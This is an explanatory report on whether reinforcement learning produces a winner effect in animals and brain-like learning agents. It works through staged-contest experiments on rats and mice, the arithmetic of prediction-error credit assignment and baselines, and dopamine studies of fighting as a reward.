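# Success-reinforced aggression in reinforcement learning and brain-like learning agents

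## The winner effect and the argument that reward learning produces it

The winner effect occurs when winning a contest raises the chance of winning the next one, and the loser effect occurs when losing lowers it. Biologists have reported both across much of the animal kingdom. In *Winner and loser effects*, Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024) pooled 168 effect sizes from arachnids, crustaceans, fishes, insects, mammals and reptiles. They found that animals won about two-thirds of their later fights after a win and lost about two-thirds after a loss.

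Why a win has this effect is less settled. One possible explanation is ordinary learning from reward. An animal that attacks and wins finds winning rewarding, so it attacks more readily the next time, and may well win more often as a result. Engineers build artificial agents that learn in much the same way. If this explanation is right and complete, any agent that learns like this should show a winner effect with nothing extra built in, whether it is a rat, a program in a simulated world or a brain-like AGI (a hypothetical general artificial intelligence with learning algorithms similar to those of the human brain).

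### Staged wins and fresh opponents

Strong animals win fights and stay strong, so an animal that won yesterday will probably win today even if yesterday's win didn't change it. This makes it easy to mistake a lasting difference in strength for a winner effect.

Bégin, Beaugrand and Zayan (1996) calculated how large an apparent winner effect can be when fighting ability settles every contest and experience has no effect. If three animals, A, B and C, are chosen at random and A beats B, three orders of strength remain possible (A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B). All three are equally likely, and A also beats C in two of them. Earlier winners should therefore beat neutral opponents two-thirds of the time without any winner effect. By the same reasoning, they should beat earlier losers from other contests five times in six, or 83% of the time. A researcher who lets the animals sort themselves into winners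 and losers needs win rates above these figures, not just above one half, to show a winner effect.

Selection alone could produce the two-thirds that Yan and colleagues found in their pooled data. However, the pool includes both experiments in which the animals sorted themselves into winners and losers and experiments in which the winners were chosen at random, for which the right comparison is one half. Yan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of experiment, which suggests that selection does not account for the whole effect. This evidence is weak because a real difference can easily go undetected, and they still advise researchers to stop using self-sorted winners.

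The remedy is a staged win, in which the experimenter picks an animal at random and gives it an opponent that is almost sure to lose, so that the winner is not simply the stronger animal. This requires knowing in advance which animal will lose, which is not possible for some species. *Contest experience enhances aggressive behaviour in a fly*, a study of tephritid fruit flies, used a knockout tournament instead because, for most flies of that family, researchers have no reliable way to predict who will win a fight.

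The opponent in the second contest should be a stranger that has had no recent fights and is closely matched in size. If the winner meets the same rival again, the rival may give way because it recognises the animal that beat it, and then the loser's memory explains the result. This could happen in some species, as the fish that Li and colleagues (2014) studied can tell familiar kin from unfamiliar kin. An opponent that has just lost to another animal is also unsuitable, because it has a loser effect of its own.

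An experiment on rats meets these conditions fairly well. Lehner, Rutte and Taborsky (2011), in *Rats Benefit from Winner and Loser Effects*, picked twelve male wild-type Norway rats at random and paired each with a rat from a laboratory strain that fights poorly. Each pair was put in two cages joined by a tube, with a food pellet in the far cage. All twelve wild-type rats won. After a twenty-minute break, each met an unfamiliar wild-type rat of the same weight with no fighting experience. Eight won, one lost, and three contests had no clear winner. The sample is small, but eight wins in nine decided contests is well above an even split.

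In a companion experiment, Lehner and colleagues arranged for ten other rats to lose to slightly heavier animals that had already won an encounter. All ten then lost to a matched stranger as well. The effect of the first encounter therefore depended on how it ended, which is evidence against the idea that any encounter, won or lost, rouses a rat to fight harder.

Experiments on people can be harder to interpret. *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans* (Smith and Dukas, 2024) reports an experiment in which volunteers played two rounds of a shooting game, each supposedly against another participant. A computer supplied the opponents. To stage a win or a loss, each volunteer was randomly given a weak or strong opponent in the first round, then a new opponent of standard strength in the second. First-round winners did better in the second round than first-round losers. However, a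 loser effect alone would also produce this gap, so the comparison does not show how much of it came from winning.

### Aggression as something an agent does

Researchers use "winner effect" in different ways. Smith and Dukas list several meanings: a narrow one, that earlier winners win more; a looser one, that earlier winners behave more aggressively; and their own, which covers every trait that changes after a win. This report uses the narrow meaning, with the causal condition attached. Increased aggression is therefore separate from the winner effect, and the claim that it leads to more wins is a step in the argument that needs support.

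Aggression has no uniform definition, as Stevenson and Rillich (2012) point out in *The Decision to Fight or Flee*. Biologists who stage fights measure it by the animals' acts. Stevenson and Rillich score cricket fights on a scale that runs from mutual avoidance, through fencing with the antennae and spreading the jaws, to an all-out grapple. Lehner and colleagues recorded broadside approaches, chases and fights. Similarly, aggression here means acts by which one agent threatens, attacks or drives off another. An agent has become more aggressive if, in the same situation, it is more likely to act this way, does so sooner or escalates further. This definition doesn't require anger or an intention to harm, so it can apply to a program that controls a figure in a simulated world as well as to a rat.

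Counting aggressive acts can make the quickest attackers look the least aggressive, though. In *Winning fights elevates testosterone levels in California mice and enhances future ability to win fights*, Oyegbile and Marler (2005) gave male mice up to three staged wins and then a larger, unfamiliar opponent. Among the mice that won this last fight, those with more previous wins attacked sooner but made fewer attacks in total, apparently because their opponents froze sooner.

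### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without being told which action was correct.

The value of a situation or an action is the future reward that the agent expects from it. Value can differ from immediate reward. A rat that has just driven its rival away from the tube has eaten nothing yet, but its situation has value if food usually follows. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, an agent that faces a rival might attack 30% of the time, wait 50% and retreat 20%.

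Learning starts from the reward prediction error, which is the reward received, plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before. In the notation of *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the error is

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward, $V(S_t)$ and $V(S_{t+1})$ are the values of the situations before and after the action, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The agent then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one. Say that an agent puts the value of facing a rival at 0.5, that a win is worth 1, and that nothing follows the win. The error on winning is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent corrects a tenth of each error, its estimate rises to 0.55. A loss worth 0 would have given an error of −0.5 and an estimate of 0.45. Many algorithms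 use the same error to adjust the policy as well, so that actions which come before a positive error become more probable.

A fight is a series of actions, and the reward may come only at the end. Credit assignment means deciding which earlier actions (or, in an agent that plans, which earlier thoughts) a reward should strengthen. *Truncating Temporal Differences*, a paper on learning algorithms, stresses that these actions may come several steps before the outcome. The crudest method, mentioned in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, is to wait for the end and then reward all the actions taken if the result was good. Under that method, a useless lunge early in the fight gets as much credit as the bite that settled it. More common methods update their estimates of future reward at every step, using each new prediction in place of the outcome that has not arrived yet.

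Brains seem to contain something like the error term. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that the cells fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the cells fired in a burst at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the time the juice was due.

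### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument that reward learning produces a winner effect runs as follows.

1. Winning is rewarding, in itself or through what it secures, such as food, territory or mates.
2. A win gives a positive prediction error.
3. The learning process credits that error to the aggressive acts before the win, and so makes those acts more likely.
4. The strengthened tendency carries over to new opponents.
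5. More aggression brings more wins, and those wins strengthen it again.

If reward learning explains the rats' behaviour, beating the weaker rat was rewarding, perhaps in itself and perhaps because it cleared the way to the food pellet. The rat would not have fully expected to win, so the win would have produced a positive prediction error, which strengthened the chasing and shoving that came just before it. The stranger that appeared twenty minutes later would have been similar enough to the first opponent to set off the same behaviour, so the rat attacked early and won. That second win would have strengthened the behaviour further. The experiment does not show that this happened, and other explanations also predict the rats' behaviour.

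Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, sort the possible mechanisms by whether a contest changes the animal's ability, the rules that govern its behaviour, or an internal state such as its self-assessment (its estimate of its own fighting ability). The five premises describe a change in the rules.

The argument depends on premise 4 because the winner effect is tested against a new opponent. An agent could learn from reward to attack only the particular rival it had already beaten, and it would then show no winner effect. Carrying over what was learned with one opponent to another is called generalisation.

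The first half of premise 5, that more aggression brings more wins, is needed even for a winner effect after a single victory. Premises 1 to 4 imply only that the agent attacks strangers more readily, and it may start fights that it then loses. In Oyegbile and Marler's experiment on mice, one staged win shortened the time to the first attack, but the chance of winning the final fight rose significantly only after three. With ten mice in each group, a smaller rise after one or two wins could have gone unnoticed, and the attack times come only from mice that won. Still, attack speed and the chance of winning are separate measures, and the argument requires both to increase.

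The second half of premise 5 closes the loop, and only a stronger conclusion requires it.

### Can, must and compounds

The argument can be taken to support quite different conclusions. The most modest is that reward learning *can* produce a winner effect, which one working example is enough to establish. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* offers a candidate, a simulation in which animals learn from their fights with other members of their group. At the end of a season, the modellers let the survivors recover from their injuries and matched each with a new opponent of equal fighting ability. Top-ranked animals showed a winner effect, and low-ranked animals showed a noticeably stronger loser effect. The modellers built premise 4 into the simulation by assuming that the animals remembered what they had learned and generalised it to strangers,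 which is acceptable for a claim about what can happen.

Showing that reward learning *must* produce the effect is much harder. The claim is that every agent that learns from reward prediction errors will become more likely to win after winning by aggression, whatever its reward, method of credit assignment or environment. Premises 1 to 4 and the first half of premise 5 would have to hold for all such agents, and a single agent for which they fail would refute the claim. More examples of the effect would not prove it, and neither would more experiments on rats, because their hormones and long history of natural selection could also contribute to the effect.

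A further claim is that the effect *compounds*, meaning that each win strengthens aggression in a way that makes the next win strengthen it by more. If an agent's chance of attacking rises from 50% to 60%, then to 65% and then to 67% over three wins, its winner effect is shrinking, provided that attacking helps it win. If the chance rises from 50% to 55%, then to 65% and then to 80%, the effect has compounded so far. Both agents are in the loop of premise 5, so showing that the effect compounds requires showing that the increases grow from one win to the next, as well as that the loop exists.

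Perkes and Laskowski build such a loop into a model without reward. An animal that expects to win puts in more effort, which makes a win more likely, and winning raises its estimate of its own ability. The loop is therefore not evidence of reward learning either.

The usual design, one staged win followed by one test, measures only the effect of the first win, so it cannot distinguish an effect that compounds from one that fades. Oyegbile and Marler's mice had up to three wins before a final fight, but the two relevant measures from that fight conflict. Mice attacked sooner after one win than after none, and a second and third win made them no quicker. Their opponents, however, froze sooner against mice with three wins than against mice with one or two.

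## How prediction-error learning credits an attack, and when the credit runs out

We can test three of the five premises with arithmetic alone: that a win gives a positive prediction error (premise 2), that this error strengthens the attacks that came before it (premise 3), and that further wins keep strengthening them (premise 5). We grant premises 1 and 4 for now by assuming that every win is worth a reward of 1 and that all opponents are alike. The outcome then depends mostly on whether the learner compares each win with what it expected.

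### The update rules

The simplest learner only predicts. After every step, it corrects its value estimate $V$ by a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the prediction error $\delta_t$:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

This is temporal-difference learning, and the name refers to the difference between two successive predictions inside the error.

A learner that also has to act needs something more. One option is to keep a separate value, $Q$, for each action in each situation. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives two standard rules of this kind. The first is Sarsa:

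$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1}) - Q(S_t,A_t)]$$

The second, Q-learning, is the same except that it uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. With either rule, the agent mostly picks the action with the highest value.

The two rules can assign different values to risky actions. In one of the book's examples, an agent has to walk past a cliff and makes a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off. Sarsa takes the random moves into account and learns a longer, safer path. Similarly, in a fight at close quarters, the agent's occasional blunders would lower the value Sarsa assigns to the attack that led there, but not the value Q-learning assigns to it.

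Actor-critic learning splits the job in two. The critic keeps $V$ and computes the error. The actor keeps a numerical preference $H$ for each action, and the softmax formula turns these preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{H(a)}}{\sum_b e^{H(b)}}$$

With two actions, only the gap between their preferences matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 5 gives 99%. After the agent takes action $A$, the actor makes the change

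$$H(A) \leftarrow H(A) + \beta\,\delta\,(1-\pi(A))$$

and moves the preferences for the other actions the opposite way. Here $\beta$ is the actor's learning rate, and $1-\pi(A)$, the softmax factor, makes the changes smaller as the action becomes more certain. The actor learns only from the critic's errors, so when they stop, its learning stops too.

### How credit reaches the opening moves

In a simple example, an agent approaches, threatens and bites, and the bite wins the fight for a reward of 1. All values start at 0, the critic's learning rate is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the first fight, the only error comes with the win, so only the bite's value rises, to 0.2. In the second fight, moving from the threat to the bite gives an error of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the threat gets its first credit. The approach gets its first credit in the third fight, from an error of only about 0.03. If the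 agent keeps winning, the values rise toward 0.81 for the approach, 0.9 for the threat and 1 for the bite. Discounting therefore reduces the value of the earlier steps only partly, but credit takes several fights to reach them.

A learner like this would not start its next fight any sooner after a single win, but Oyegbile and Marler's mice attacked sooner after one staged win. If reward learning explains this, either credit reaches the earlier steps faster than it does in this learner, or the mice went through several rounds of fighting in that one encounter.

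Eligibility traces carry credit back faster. Each situation and act leaves a trace that shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every later step, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each error changes every estimate and preference in proportion to its trace. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.9, the first win credits the bite in full, the threat at 81% and the approach at 66%. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the one-step learner, and setting both numbers to 1 credits every move equally. Traces also credit a pause or a sniff that happened to come before the bite. Only later fights in which the same pause comes before a loss can correct this.

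A rise in value adds to the prediction error just as a reward does, so driving a rival away can strengthen the attack before the animal has eaten anything. The effect lasts only as long as food usually follows. Sutton and Barto describe a similar pattern in experiments where animals learn about a new signal because it is paired with one that used to predict a reward. The response to the new signal grows at first, then fades because the reward never comes.

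Premise 3 can still fail, because credit tends to go to whatever first makes the win predictable. In an effect called blocking, an animal that already knows one signal predicts an event learns little about a second signal that arrives with the first. The temporal-difference model predicts an exception when the second signal starts earlier. The animal should then learn to use the second signal as the predictor, and the first signal's association with the event should weaken. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed this in rabbits in 1987, according to *Reinforcement Learning*.

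When an agent regularly beats small rivals, the sight of one comes to predict a win. The positive prediction error then occurs when the agent sees the rival, before any attack. Because the attack then brings nothing unexpected, it gets little further credit. The error instead strengthens whatever the agent did to find the rival. Such an agent would learn to look for weak opponents, and its readiness to attack them would level off.

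### A streak of staged wins

The fading of credit is easiest to see when each fight is a single step. In this example, an agent faces one weak opponent after another, and it attacks and wins every time. The value it assigns to facing a rival starts at 0, the critic's learning rate is 0.2, and the actor's is 0.1. The example omits the softmax factor to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Win | Value before | Prediction error | Total rise in preference for attack |
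|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 2nd | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.180 |
| 3rd | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.244 |
| 4th | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.295 |
| 10th | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.446 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

Each error is four-fifths of the one before, so the errors of an endless streak add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The actor adds a tenth of that total to the preference for attack, so the preference can rise by at most 0.5. An agent that starts out attacking half the time ends up attacking 62% of the time, or 61% with the softmax factor restored. Nearly half of the gain comes from the first three wins. As the streak continues, the agent comes to fully expect a win, so the errors shrink toward zero and further wins barely change the preference.

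This ceiling depends on the learning rates. The total gain in preference is the reward minus the starting value, multiplied by the actor's learning rate and divided by the critic's. If the actor learned ten times as fast, the preference would rise by 5, enough to make the agent attack 99% of the time. An agent with a fast actor and a slow critic can therefore become very aggressive before the credit runs out.

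Premise 2 fails if the agent expects more from a fight than a win delivers. Engineers sometimes deliberately set starting values unrealistically high, because a learner whose early rewards all fall short of its estimates will try other actions. If such an agent valued a fight at 3, a win worth 1 would give an error of −2, and the agent would attack less after winning. If attacking helps it win, it would also be less likely to win the next contest. A reward learner therefore doesn't have to show a winner effect.

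A loss after a winning streak has a large effect. After ten wins the value is 0.89, so a loss worth 0 gives an error of −0.89. After a very long streak the error is close to −1, and the loss lowers the preference by about 0.1, a fifth of what the streak added. The next win gives an error of only 0.2 and restores a small part of that drop.

As long as the agent attacks every time, each prediction error changes its value by a fifth of the error and its preference by a tenth, so the total change in preference is always half the total change in value. The agent's readiness to attack depends on its recent wins and losses, and it keeps no separate count of its wins.

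Expectation also determines how much of a contest's effect comes from winning and how much from losing. If the value beforehand is $V$, a win gives an error of $1 - V$ and a loss gives an error of $-V$. For an underdog with $V = 0.1$, these errors are 0.9 and −0.1, so most of the change comes from winning. For a favourite with $V = 0.9$, they are 0.1 and −0.9. The difference between the two errors is 1 in both cases. An experiment that compares winners only with losers, as Smith and Dukas's shooting game did, would therefore not show that the effect of winning shrinks as the expectation of winning rises. Detecting this would take a third group with no earlier contest, and participants who differ in how strongly they expect to win.

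Oyegbile and Marler's small experiment gives mixed evidence about how fast the critic learns. Attack times fell after one win and then fell no further, which suggests very fast learning. But the chance of winning rose significantly only after three wins, which does not suggest learning that fast.

### When the agent can choose to yield

In the streak the agent attacked every time. Now let it choose between attacking and yielding. An attack wins 60% of the time, so it returns 0.6 on average, and yielding always returns 0.2, perhaps in leftovers. If $p$ is the probability that the agent attacks, a critic that has caught up puts the value of facing a rival at $0.6p + 0.2(1-p)$. The mean error after an attack is then

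$$0.6 - [0.6p + 0.2(1-p)] = 0.4\,(1-p)$$

The mean error is 0.2 when the agent attacks half the time, 0.04 when it attacks 90% of the time and 0.004 at 99%. It stays positive because attacking brings more reward on average than yielding, so the agent drifts towards attacking every time. As yielding becomes rare, the critic's value comes to reflect almost only the rewards of attacking, and the learning signal fades. The agent's chance of winning a contest rises from 30% when it attacks half the time to 54% when it attacks 90% of the time, but it cannot pass 60%.

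At $p = 0.9$, a win gives an error of 0.44 and a loss gives −0.56. These errors nearly cancel over many contests, since 0.6 × 0.44 − 0.4 × 0.56 is only 0.04. A single win still makes the agent more likely to attack than it was just before, but only slightly, because the softmax factor has fallen to 0.1. A winner effect can therefore persist from one contest to the next after the agent's overall tendency to attack has almost stopped rising.

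Sarsa and Q-learning reach a different end point because they compare the return from each attack with the returns from past attacks. Their values settle at 0.6 for attacking and 0.2 for yielding, and the agent's behaviour then depends on how it turns those values into choices. If it puts them directly into the softmax formula, it attacks 60% of the time and stays there. If it takes the higher-valued action nine times in ten and chooses at random otherwise, it attacks 95% of the time.

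Attacking becomes more frequent only if it earns more reward on average than the alternative, and winning most fights doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that injuries subtract 0.5 from the reward for every attack, whether the agent wins or loses. The agent still wins 60% of its fights, but an attack now returns only 0.1 on average, less than the 0.2 from yielding. At $p = 0.5$ the mean error after an attack is −0.05. Each win still gives a positive error (0.35), but the negative errors from losses outweigh the positive ones, and the agent gradually learns to yield.

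These figures assume that the opponents stay the same. If they learn to yield, the return on attacking rises and the signal can revive.

### Learners that ignore what they expected

Some learners don't compare the reward with a prediction. Plain REINFORCE, for example, uses the actor's rule with the raw reward in place of the prediction error. If we again leave out the softmax factor, every win adds 0.1 to the preference for attack. Five wins raise the preference by 0.5, as much as the endless streak did for the actor-critic learner. After fifty wins it has risen by 5, and the agent attacks 99% of the time. With the softmax factor included, the additions shrink as attack becomes more likely, and fifty wins raise the probability of attack from 50% to about 90%.

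This learner also shows no loser effect unless losing carries a negative reward, because a loss worth 0 changes nothing. If every contest brought some food whatever the result, even lost fights would strengthen attack. Sutton and Barto tested learners that chose among ten actions whose average rewards were all near 4. The high level of the rewards did not affect a learner that subtracted its average past reward. A learner without the subtraction did much worse over 1,000 choices, because the rewards strengthened nearly every action it tried.

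Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used simple learning models to track how people's behaviour changes with experience in experimental games. In the basic form of Roth–Erev learning, each action has a propensity. The learner adds every payoff to the propensity of the action that earned it, and picks each action with probability proportional to its propensity. If attacking and yielding both start at 1 and each win adds 1, the probability of attack rises from 50% to 67%, 75% and 80% over three wins. Each win adds the same amount but changes behaviour less than the last, because the total propensity keeps growing. Learning curves in people and animals also tend to be steepest at the start, a regularity psychologists call the power law of practice.

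Over many contests, even these learners respond to how an action's payoff compares with the payoffs of other actions. *Reinforcement learning and the power law of practice* shows that Roth–Erev learning follows, up to an error term, equations of the replicator type, in which an action becomes more frequent if its payoff is above average. *Small steps no more* (Mei et al., 2025) derives a similar result for REINFORCE without any subtraction. When there are two actions, the average change in the preference for the better one is the learning rate times $p(1-p)$ times the difference in payoff. With the payoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, this change falls from 0.1 times the learning rate at $p = 0.5$ to 0.036 times the rate at $p = 0.9$, so on average the signal fades here as well.

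### Early luck and the baseline

A learner's baseline is the amount it subtracts from the reward before updating its preferences. In actor-critic learning the baseline is the critic's value, and in plain REINFORCE it is zero. Sutton and Barto prove that a baseline doesn't affect the average update if it doesn't depend on the chosen action. Raising one preference makes some actions more likely and others less likely, and these changes in probability sum to zero, so the effect of subtracting the same amount from every reward cancels out on average.

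The baseline can matter a great deal for a single agent, though, which has only one history. Engineers had mostly used baselines to make updates less noisy, but *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that they also affect how quickly a learner commits to its early choices. When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the agent strengthens whatever it has just done, good or bad, and is likely to repeat it. When the baseline is high, most rewards fall below it, and the agent keeps trying alternatives.

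In the paper's simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The baseline is −1, so the learner treats the rewards as 2 and 1 and strengthens whichever action it takes. It uses natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, which removes the damping that the softmax factor provides. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates, the share of runs that settled on the zero-reward action rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%. Any baseline between 0 and 1 avoids this, because every update then favours the better action.

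A second example is closer to the case of a successful fighter. The agents chose among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and began by choosing the worst about 88% of the time. Chung and colleagues compared a low baseline with a high one that made the updates equally noisy. Some of the fifteen runs with the low baseline ended on the action worth 0.7, while all the runs with the high baseline ended on the best action. If attacking is worth 0.7 and sharing the food is worth 1, an agent with a low baseline may settle on attacking just because attacking succeeded first.

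An agent can settle permanently on one action only if its chance of trying alternatives falls fast enough. Mei and colleagues (2023) worked out how fast in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. If an agent's chance of doing something other than attacking starts at 1/2 and halves with each attack, the chance that it attacks forever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. If the chance of doing something else falls more slowly, from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which shrinks to zero, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually.

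Natural policy gradient without a baseline can settle on an action before finding the best one. Each time an action succeeds, the agent's preference for it grows by at least a fixed amount, so the probability of choosing the alternatives falls exponentially with repeated success. If the baseline is the true value of the current policy, these increases shrink as the choice becomes certain, and the agent eventually finds the best action, given a suitable learning rate.

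Moving to the best action can take a very long time. In one simulation in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, an agent with this baseline and very noisy rewards began by choosing the second-best of twenty actions 88% of the time. It took about eight million steps to move to the best action, even though it was given the true value of its policy, which an animal or a practical artificial agent has to learn. A critic that starts at 0 acts as a low baseline until it learns that value, which is why the first wins in the staged streak earned so much credit.

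Even without a baseline, plain REINFORCE avoids committing permanently to a worse action, because it keeps the softmax factor. *Small steps no more* proves that it converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. In the paper's simulations, which had four actions and ran for a million steps, all ten runs found the best action at learning rates of 1 and 10. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were.

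This proof covers single-step choices, but a fight involves many steps. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* extends the proof of eventual success to many-step tasks for natural policy gradient with the true value as its baseline, provided that the agent can start in any situation and learns from the true values of its actions. Chung and colleagues compared low and high baselines in a simulated many-step task, a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the two nearer rooms and a goal worth 1 in the furthest. With low baselines, the agent's choices became predictable sooner and tended to earn less. In one case it settled on a policy that reached no goal. With higher baselines, the agent earned more but never fully settled on the best route. These results match the pattern in the simpler problems, but they come from a single environment.

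### Which learners satisfy premise 5

The second half of premise 5 requires each new win to strengthen aggression again. Actor-critic learners, Sarsa and Q-learning satisfy this only while a win brings more reward than predicted. In the staged streak, wins stop exceeding the prediction, and when the agent can choose its actions, losses eventually cancel the effect of wins. Learners that subtract nothing from the reward satisfy the requirement more fully, because every win adds to the preference for attack, however many came before. But of these learners, only natural policy gradient can lock an agent permanently into attacking when another action would bring more reward.

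Compounding requires each increase to be larger than the last. None of these learners adds a growing amount to its preference for attack, but the probability of attack can still rise by growing steps for a while, because the softmax curve is flat near 0% and steeper in the middle. For example, if a plain REINFORCE agent with a learning rate of 0.1 attacks 5% of the time, its first three winning attacks raise that figure by about 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points. The steps grow until it attacks about a third of the time, then shrink.

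The actor-critic agent from the staged streak, also started at 5%, gains about 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 points, because its errors shrink faster than the curve steepens. In Roth–Erev learning, the gains never grow. Reward learning therefore need not compound, and in these examples it does so only in an agent that rarely attacks and does not compare rewards with its expectations. For an agent that already attacks often, compounding would need something else, such as a higher learning rate for wins than for losses, or a mood that makes later rewards seem larger.

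## Whether winning is a reward to animals

The examples in the previous section assumed that every win earned a reward of 1. Premise 1 is false for any animal that does not find winning rewarding. Researchers have to infer how rewarding a win is from behaviour, mainly from whether an animal returns to a place where it has won and whether it will work for another fight. These behaviours cannot establish premise 2, that a win gives a positive prediction error. The evidence for premise 2 comes from measuring dopamine and interfering with it.

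### Returning to the place of a win

In a conditioned place preference test, an animal repeatedly has an experience in one of two compartments that it can tell apart, and spends equal time in the other without it. The experimenter then lets the animal move freely between the two without the experience. If it spends more time than it did before training in the compartment where it had the experience, the experience was probably rewarding. Researchers use the same test for food and addictive drugs.

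In *An appetite for aggressive behavior?*, Börchers, Carl and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 12 male and 11 female rats. They divided a one-metre-square arena into halves with different visual cues and let each rat roam for 20 minutes to see which half it liked less. That half became the fighting side. On each of four training days, the rat spent ten minutes there with an unfamiliar rat of its own sex that was about 30% lighter, and ten minutes alone in the other half. On the final day, it roamed freely again with no opponent present. Both males and females spent more time on the fighting side than they had before training.

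The winner gained no food, mate or territory in the arena, so any reward came from the encounter itself. But the rats lived alone and the comparison side was empty, so they may have liked the company rather than the winning. They spent more time on aggressive behaviour than on friendly behaviour, but aggression took up only 7% to 8% of each session. A peaceful companion on the other side would have made a better comparison.

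Some of the shift could also be regression to the mean. Each rat trained on the side it had liked less in a single preference test, and a preference measured once tends to look weaker the second time even without any training in between. A second experiment counts against this explanation. Börchers and colleagues trained 42 more rats in the same way. Twenty minutes before the final test, they injected half with SCH23390, a drug that blocks D1 dopamine receptors, and half with saline. The saline group shifted towards the fighting side and the drugged group did not, although both had trained on the side they liked less. When the researchers analysed the sexes separately, the difference was clear in females but only a trend in males.

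The drug acted only during the final test, after the fights were over. The result therefore shows that rats need dopamine signalling to act on the preference, but not whether they needed it to acquire the preference. To find out, researchers would have to block dopamine during training and then test the rats without the drug.

In 2016 Golden and colleagues gave male mice a similar test, and the results are evidence against both the company explanation and the idea that the reward is universal. Aggressive males came to prefer the chamber where they had met an intruder, whereas non-aggressive males came to avoid it. This is hard to explain if mice simply enjoy company. The same chance to win can therefore attract one mouse and repel another. The non-aggressive males presumably won few fights, so their avoidance does not show that they dislike winning. An animal that avoids fights will also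 rarely get the reward that might have taught it to fight.

The odds of winning may matter too. Aubry and colleagues (2022) found a place preference in male mice but not in females, even though the mice came from an unusually aggressive strain. Börchers and colleagues point out that the female mice faced intruders of their own size, while the female rats faced lighter ones they could expect to beat. If this explains the difference, premise 1 holds for females only when a win is likely. Alternatively, the two species may differ. Testing female mice with smaller intruders would help decide between these explanations.

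### Working for the chance to attack

Walking to one side of an arena takes an animal very little effort. In an operant task, the animal has to do something arbitrary, such as press a lever, to get access to an opponent. A mouse that presses the lever when no rival is in sight is not defending itself. In their review *Dopamine modulation of aggression*, Dai and Lin (2025) explain that this kind of task separates seeking a fight from the fight itself.

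Golden and colleagues trained aggressive male mice to press a lever for the chance to attack a weaker male. The mice pressed less when the experimenters silenced cells with D1 receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a dopamine-rich region central to motivation, but not when they silenced cells there with D2 receptors, the other main type. Couppis and Kennedy had earlier found that SCH23390, the blocker that Börchers and colleagues gave their rats, also makes male mice work less for a fight. Both lever-pressing and place-preference experiments therefore indicate that some males seek out fights and that D1 receptors are involved.

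How much an animal attacks does not reliably indicate how rewarding it finds fighting. According to Dai and Lin, Aleyasin and colleagues altered the level of ΔFosB, a protein that regulates reward-related behaviour, in the D1 cells of the accumbens. This changed how aggressive the mice were, but not their preference for the place where they had fought. An animal that attacks more after a win has therefore not necessarily come to value winning more.

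In nearly all these experiments the opponent was smaller or weaker, so attacking and winning went together. If attacking is rewarding in itself, an attack is reinforced even when the animal loses the fight, and aggression could grow without any wins. Winners and losers would then both become more aggressive, and the outcome would matter less than premises 1 to 3 imply. Researchers could separate the effects of attacking and winning by pairing one compartment with fights that the animal starts and loses.

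### How quickly the appetite fades

Food is less rewarding to an animal at the end of a meal, and fighting may become less rewarding after several fights. Winslow and Miczek gave aggressive male mice ten five-minute encounters with the same intruder, each followed by five minutes of rest. The number of attacks and sideways threats fell exponentially over the encounters.

Shrinking prediction errors cannot explain this decline, because they only stop an agent from becoming more aggressive. These mice attacked less and less, as they would if the reward were wearing off. They may also have been tired, or had less reason to attack a familiar intruder they had already beaten. An eleventh encounter with a new intruder would have shown how willing they still were to fight.

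Winslow and Miczek also gave some of the mice amphetamine, which raises the amount of dopamine outside cells. These mice attacked less than untreated mice in the first encounter but kept attacking in later ones, and made more attacks in total. This suggests that dopamine plays a part in the decline, although a stimulant could also have kept tired mice active.

If the decline is satiation, several wins in quick succession could teach an animal to attack less. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.8 from facing a rival, and a win is worth 1 when it is rested but only 0.3 after several fights. The next win after those fights gives a prediction error of 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which weakens the preference for attack. The animal could avoid this by learning to treat the minutes after a fight as a separate situation with a lower value.

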